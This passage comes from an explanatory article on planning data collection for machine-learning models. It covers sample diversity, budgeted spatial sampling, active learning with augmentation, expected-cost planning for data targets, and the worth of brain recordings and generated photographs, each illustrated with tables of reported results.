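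Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, asked a similar question about pretraining. They drew three equally large subsets from a collection of more than a million robot recordings, pretrained a model on each, and fine-tuned all three models on the same four tasks. The scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| How they chose the 10% | Average score |
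|---|---|
| All recordings from a tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings from every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample performed better even though 59% of its recordings showed the skills in the test, compared with 71% for the hand-picked tasks. Variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills when the researchers changed the objects and surroundings or added visual distractions.

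Some variety did harm because people demonstrate the same movement at different speeds, so a model sees nearly identical images paired with different correct answers. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the usual speed for each situation, then adjusted every recording to match. This raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. At their scale, the correction replaced about 150,000 recordings. They did not compare many demonstrators with few, so the experiment shows the harm from inconsistent speed more directly than the harm from using more people.

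The leaf-app team should therefore look for variety in farms, phones, weather and plant varieties, but give everyone who labels the photographs the same written rules.

Covering every variety of equipment may be unnecessary, though. Shi and colleagues also compared a model pretrained on one kind of robot with one pretrained on many kinds, including the type used in testing. After fine-tuning with 100 demonstrations per task on a real robot, the single-robot model scored 0.43 and the multi-robot model 0.38. In a simulated test, the multi-robot model was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task but fell behind with more than 250. The single-robot recordings were also more consistent, so their quality may explain part of the advantage.

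### Paying more to reach distant places

Distant places usually cost more to survey, so including them leaves money for fewer examples. *Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for models that make maps from satellite images. The work grew out of a problem in Togo, where the agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and can afford to add a few more.

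One study used existing data from Togo, India and the United States to simulate choosing where to collect labels on a fixed budget. Each simulation began with clusters of labelled points in a few regions, such as two of Togo's five, and new clusters in those regions were cheaper than clusters elsewhere. The study's method scores each possible sample before anyone collects the labels. It assumes that the error on each group of places falls with the square root of the number of examples from that group. The score weights each group by its share of the country and adds a term for total sample size. The method then picks the best-scoring sample within the budget.

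The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains, for one mid-sized or large budget per task. The last two columns use the new method, with administrative regions or types of satellite image as the groups.

| Task | More clusters in the same regions | As many clusters as possible | Random clusters | Balanced by region | Balanced by image type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
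| Soil in Togo | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Household consumption in India | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Population density in the US | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Tree cover in the US | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Buying the greatest number of clusters was never the best choice here. In Togo and India, even choosing clusters at random across the whole country worked better, although the same budget covered fewer places. In the US, the differences were mostly within one standard deviation, and adding clusters in the same regions scored best for population density at the smallest budget. In Togo, the advantage of the balanced samples shrank as distant regions became more expensive.

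If a team does not want to run an optimiser, choosing places to collect data at random across the target area is a good plan. It needs only a list of the places where people will use the model, and it spreads the budget much better than collecting wherever is convenient.

### Which photographs to label

When photographs are free and only the labels cost money, a team can use active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples to label. Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi describe two main ways of choosing. One favours examples the model is least certain about, and the other favours a varied set. Combining the two avoids labelling many nearly identical difficult photographs. Betti and colleagues note that active learning suits work that can be done in quick rounds, such as labelling satellite images on a screen. It suits field surveys less well, because teams usually plan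 those in a single round.

Augmentation should affect which photographs a team pays to label. If software can transform a labelled photograph into a close match for an unlabelled one, labelling the second adds little. The money is better spent on a photograph unlike any that augmentation can produce from the existing ones.

Two methods from 2020 build this idea into the selection. *LADA*, short for look-ahead data acquisition, scores an unlabelled image together with the altered versions that augmentation would make from it. It also learns which transformations give the highest scores, so the image and its augmentation are chosen together. *Deep Active Learning with Augmentation-based Consistency Estimation*, by Hong, Ha and colleagues, used two alterations both in training and in choosing what to label: cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and CutMix, which combines two images. It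 reported better results on four datasets of small images. Both papers tested their methods on research datasets that were already labelled, and neither priced the labels.

In ActiveAugment, Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi use active-learning scores to choose among altered versions of images that already have labels. The method does not choose which new images to label, and it takes extra computing without directly saving any labelling.

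The paper's experiments used between 10 and 800 labelled images, and its method's advantage over other augmentation methods was clearest on a test set that included altered copies of the images. On unaltered images from two of the four everyday datasets, no augmentation method did better than training without augmentation. The unaltered test sets had only 100 images each, so small differences between methods on them mean little.

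A team that uses active learning should still draw its test set and the subsets for its learning curves at random, because the examples that active learning selects are not typical of the rest of the data.

### What missing the target costs

The prices so far assume that the team knows how many photographs it needs, but it has only an estimate. Buying too few can delay a launch or lose a contract, and Mahmood and colleagues include this cost in the plan. Simulations in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, from the same research group, showed how far off single estimates can be.

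Let q be the total number of examples after buying, q₀ the number the team already has, c the price of each example, P the cost of missing the target and F(q) the probability that q examples are enough. For a single round of collection, the expected cost is

c·(q − q₀) + P·(1 − F(q))

The team buys examples until the next one would cost more than it is expected to save. At the best quantity q, the cost c of one more example equals the penalty P for missing the target multiplied by the probability that this example is the one that reaches it.

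Suppose the leaf-app team wants an error of 7% with strong augmentation. Its best estimate is that this will take 5,625 photographs, but several curves are plausible, and the second column gives the probabilities based on them. The last three columns give the expected cost for three possible costs of failure.

| Total photographs | Probability that they are enough | Failure costs $10,000 | Failure costs $20,000 | Failure costs $50,000 |
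|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (buy none) | 0% | **$10,000** | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 4,500 | 10% | $13,000 | $22,000 | $49,000 |
| 5,625 | 50% | $11,250 | $16,250 | $31,250 |
| 7,500 | 80% | $12,000 | **$14,000** | $20,000 |
| 9,000 | 90% | $14,000 | $15,000 | **$18,000** |
| 11,000 | 95% | $17,500 | $18,000 | $19,500 |

The amount of data the team should buy depends on the cost of failure, so it differs from the best estimate of the amount needed. If failure costs $50,000, the team should buy enough data for a 90% chance of success, but if failure costs $10,000, the cheapest plan is to buy none and accept the failure. The team should work this out before collecting data.

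Mahmood and colleagues estimate how likely a team is to need different amounts of data by repeatedly resampling the measured points on the learning curve. They fit a power law to each resample, calculate the amount of data it implies, and smooth the results into a distribution. When a team collects data over several rounds, they weight the cost of each later round by the chance that the team will need it. They call the method Learn-Optimize-Collect.

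They simulated data collection on six datasets to compare the method with buying the amount of data that a single fitted power law predicts is needed. The last column shows how much the method spent above the minimum when it met the target.

| Task | Rounds | Single curve missed the target | New method missed the target | New method's overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
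| Classifying CIFAR-10 | 5 | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| Classifying ImageNet | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| Classifying ImageNet | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| Labelling street scenes | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| Labelling street scenes | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |

Collecting in several rounds helped both methods, and combining rounds with probabilities worked best by a wide margin. Some of the improvement reflects the penalty Mahmood and colleagues set for missing a target, which equaled the cost of ten million examples on most tasks and a hundred million on ImageNet. A penalty that large favors collecting extra data. The single-curve method probably also lacked the correction factor that had made it work in the earlier study, since it missed so many targets even after five rounds.

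None of these experiments included augmentation as an option to spend money on. A team can still use the method by running the calculation once for each augmentation, with that augmentation's curve and tuning cost, and choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost.

### A second kind of data at a different price

Mahmood and colleagues also extend the method to several kinds of data with different prices, such as labelled and unlabelled street scenes. With five rounds of collection, it missed the target in 2% to 9% of cases, compared with 16% to 21% for fitted curves alone. With one round, it could cost more than fourteen times the minimum, even after they removed the most extreme 1% of results. It is evidently hard to estimate from a few small experiments how two kinds of data work together, so a team should buy a little of each first.

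Brain recordings are an unusual second source of data. Some researchers record people's brain activity while they look at images, then train a network to use similar features. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) derives a simpler rule for this case, giving how many ordinary labelled examples the recordings are worth and when they are worth their price.

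The value of the recordings has the same form as the value of slightly wrong data, including the cap on the total. With a large budget, some recordings are worth buying if the first one is worth more labelled examples than its price would buy. The best number of recordings to buy levels off as the budget grows, because the cap stays fixed.

The leaf-app team could use the same reasoning for generated photographs. Suppose m generated photographs, weighted well, are worth m/(1 + m/1,000) real ones. The first is then as good as a real photograph, and no number of them is worth more than 1,000 real ones. If a generated photograph costs p dollars and a real one costs $2, the best number to buy is 1,000·(√(2/p) − 1).

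| Price of a generated photograph, including checks | Number to buy | Worth in real photographs | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 9,000 | 900 | $1,620 |
| 50 cents | 1,000 | 500 | $500 |
| $1 | 414 | 293 | $172 |
| $2 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The cost of human checking can therefore determine whether generated photographs are worth using. At 2 cents each they are a bargain, but they save very little if a plant specialist has to inspect each one for a dollar. The saving is the same whether the team plans to spend $10,000 or $1 million on real photographs, so it is a small part of a large budget.

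Price is the obstacle to collecting brain recordings. In a simulation, Lewis and colleagues found that the recordings were not worth collecting once each cost 20 times as much as a label, even though the assumptions favoured brain data. Their model was linear and trained on simulated recordings, so the ratio of 20 is only a rough guide for real networks.

They also found that, with large samples, the recordings helped only by teaching the model to ignore the parts of the input that the brain ignores. Teaching a model what to ignore is also one of the main benefits of augmentation, so recordings may add less to a model that already trains on altered copies. A team should measure their value against the augmented model before paying for more.
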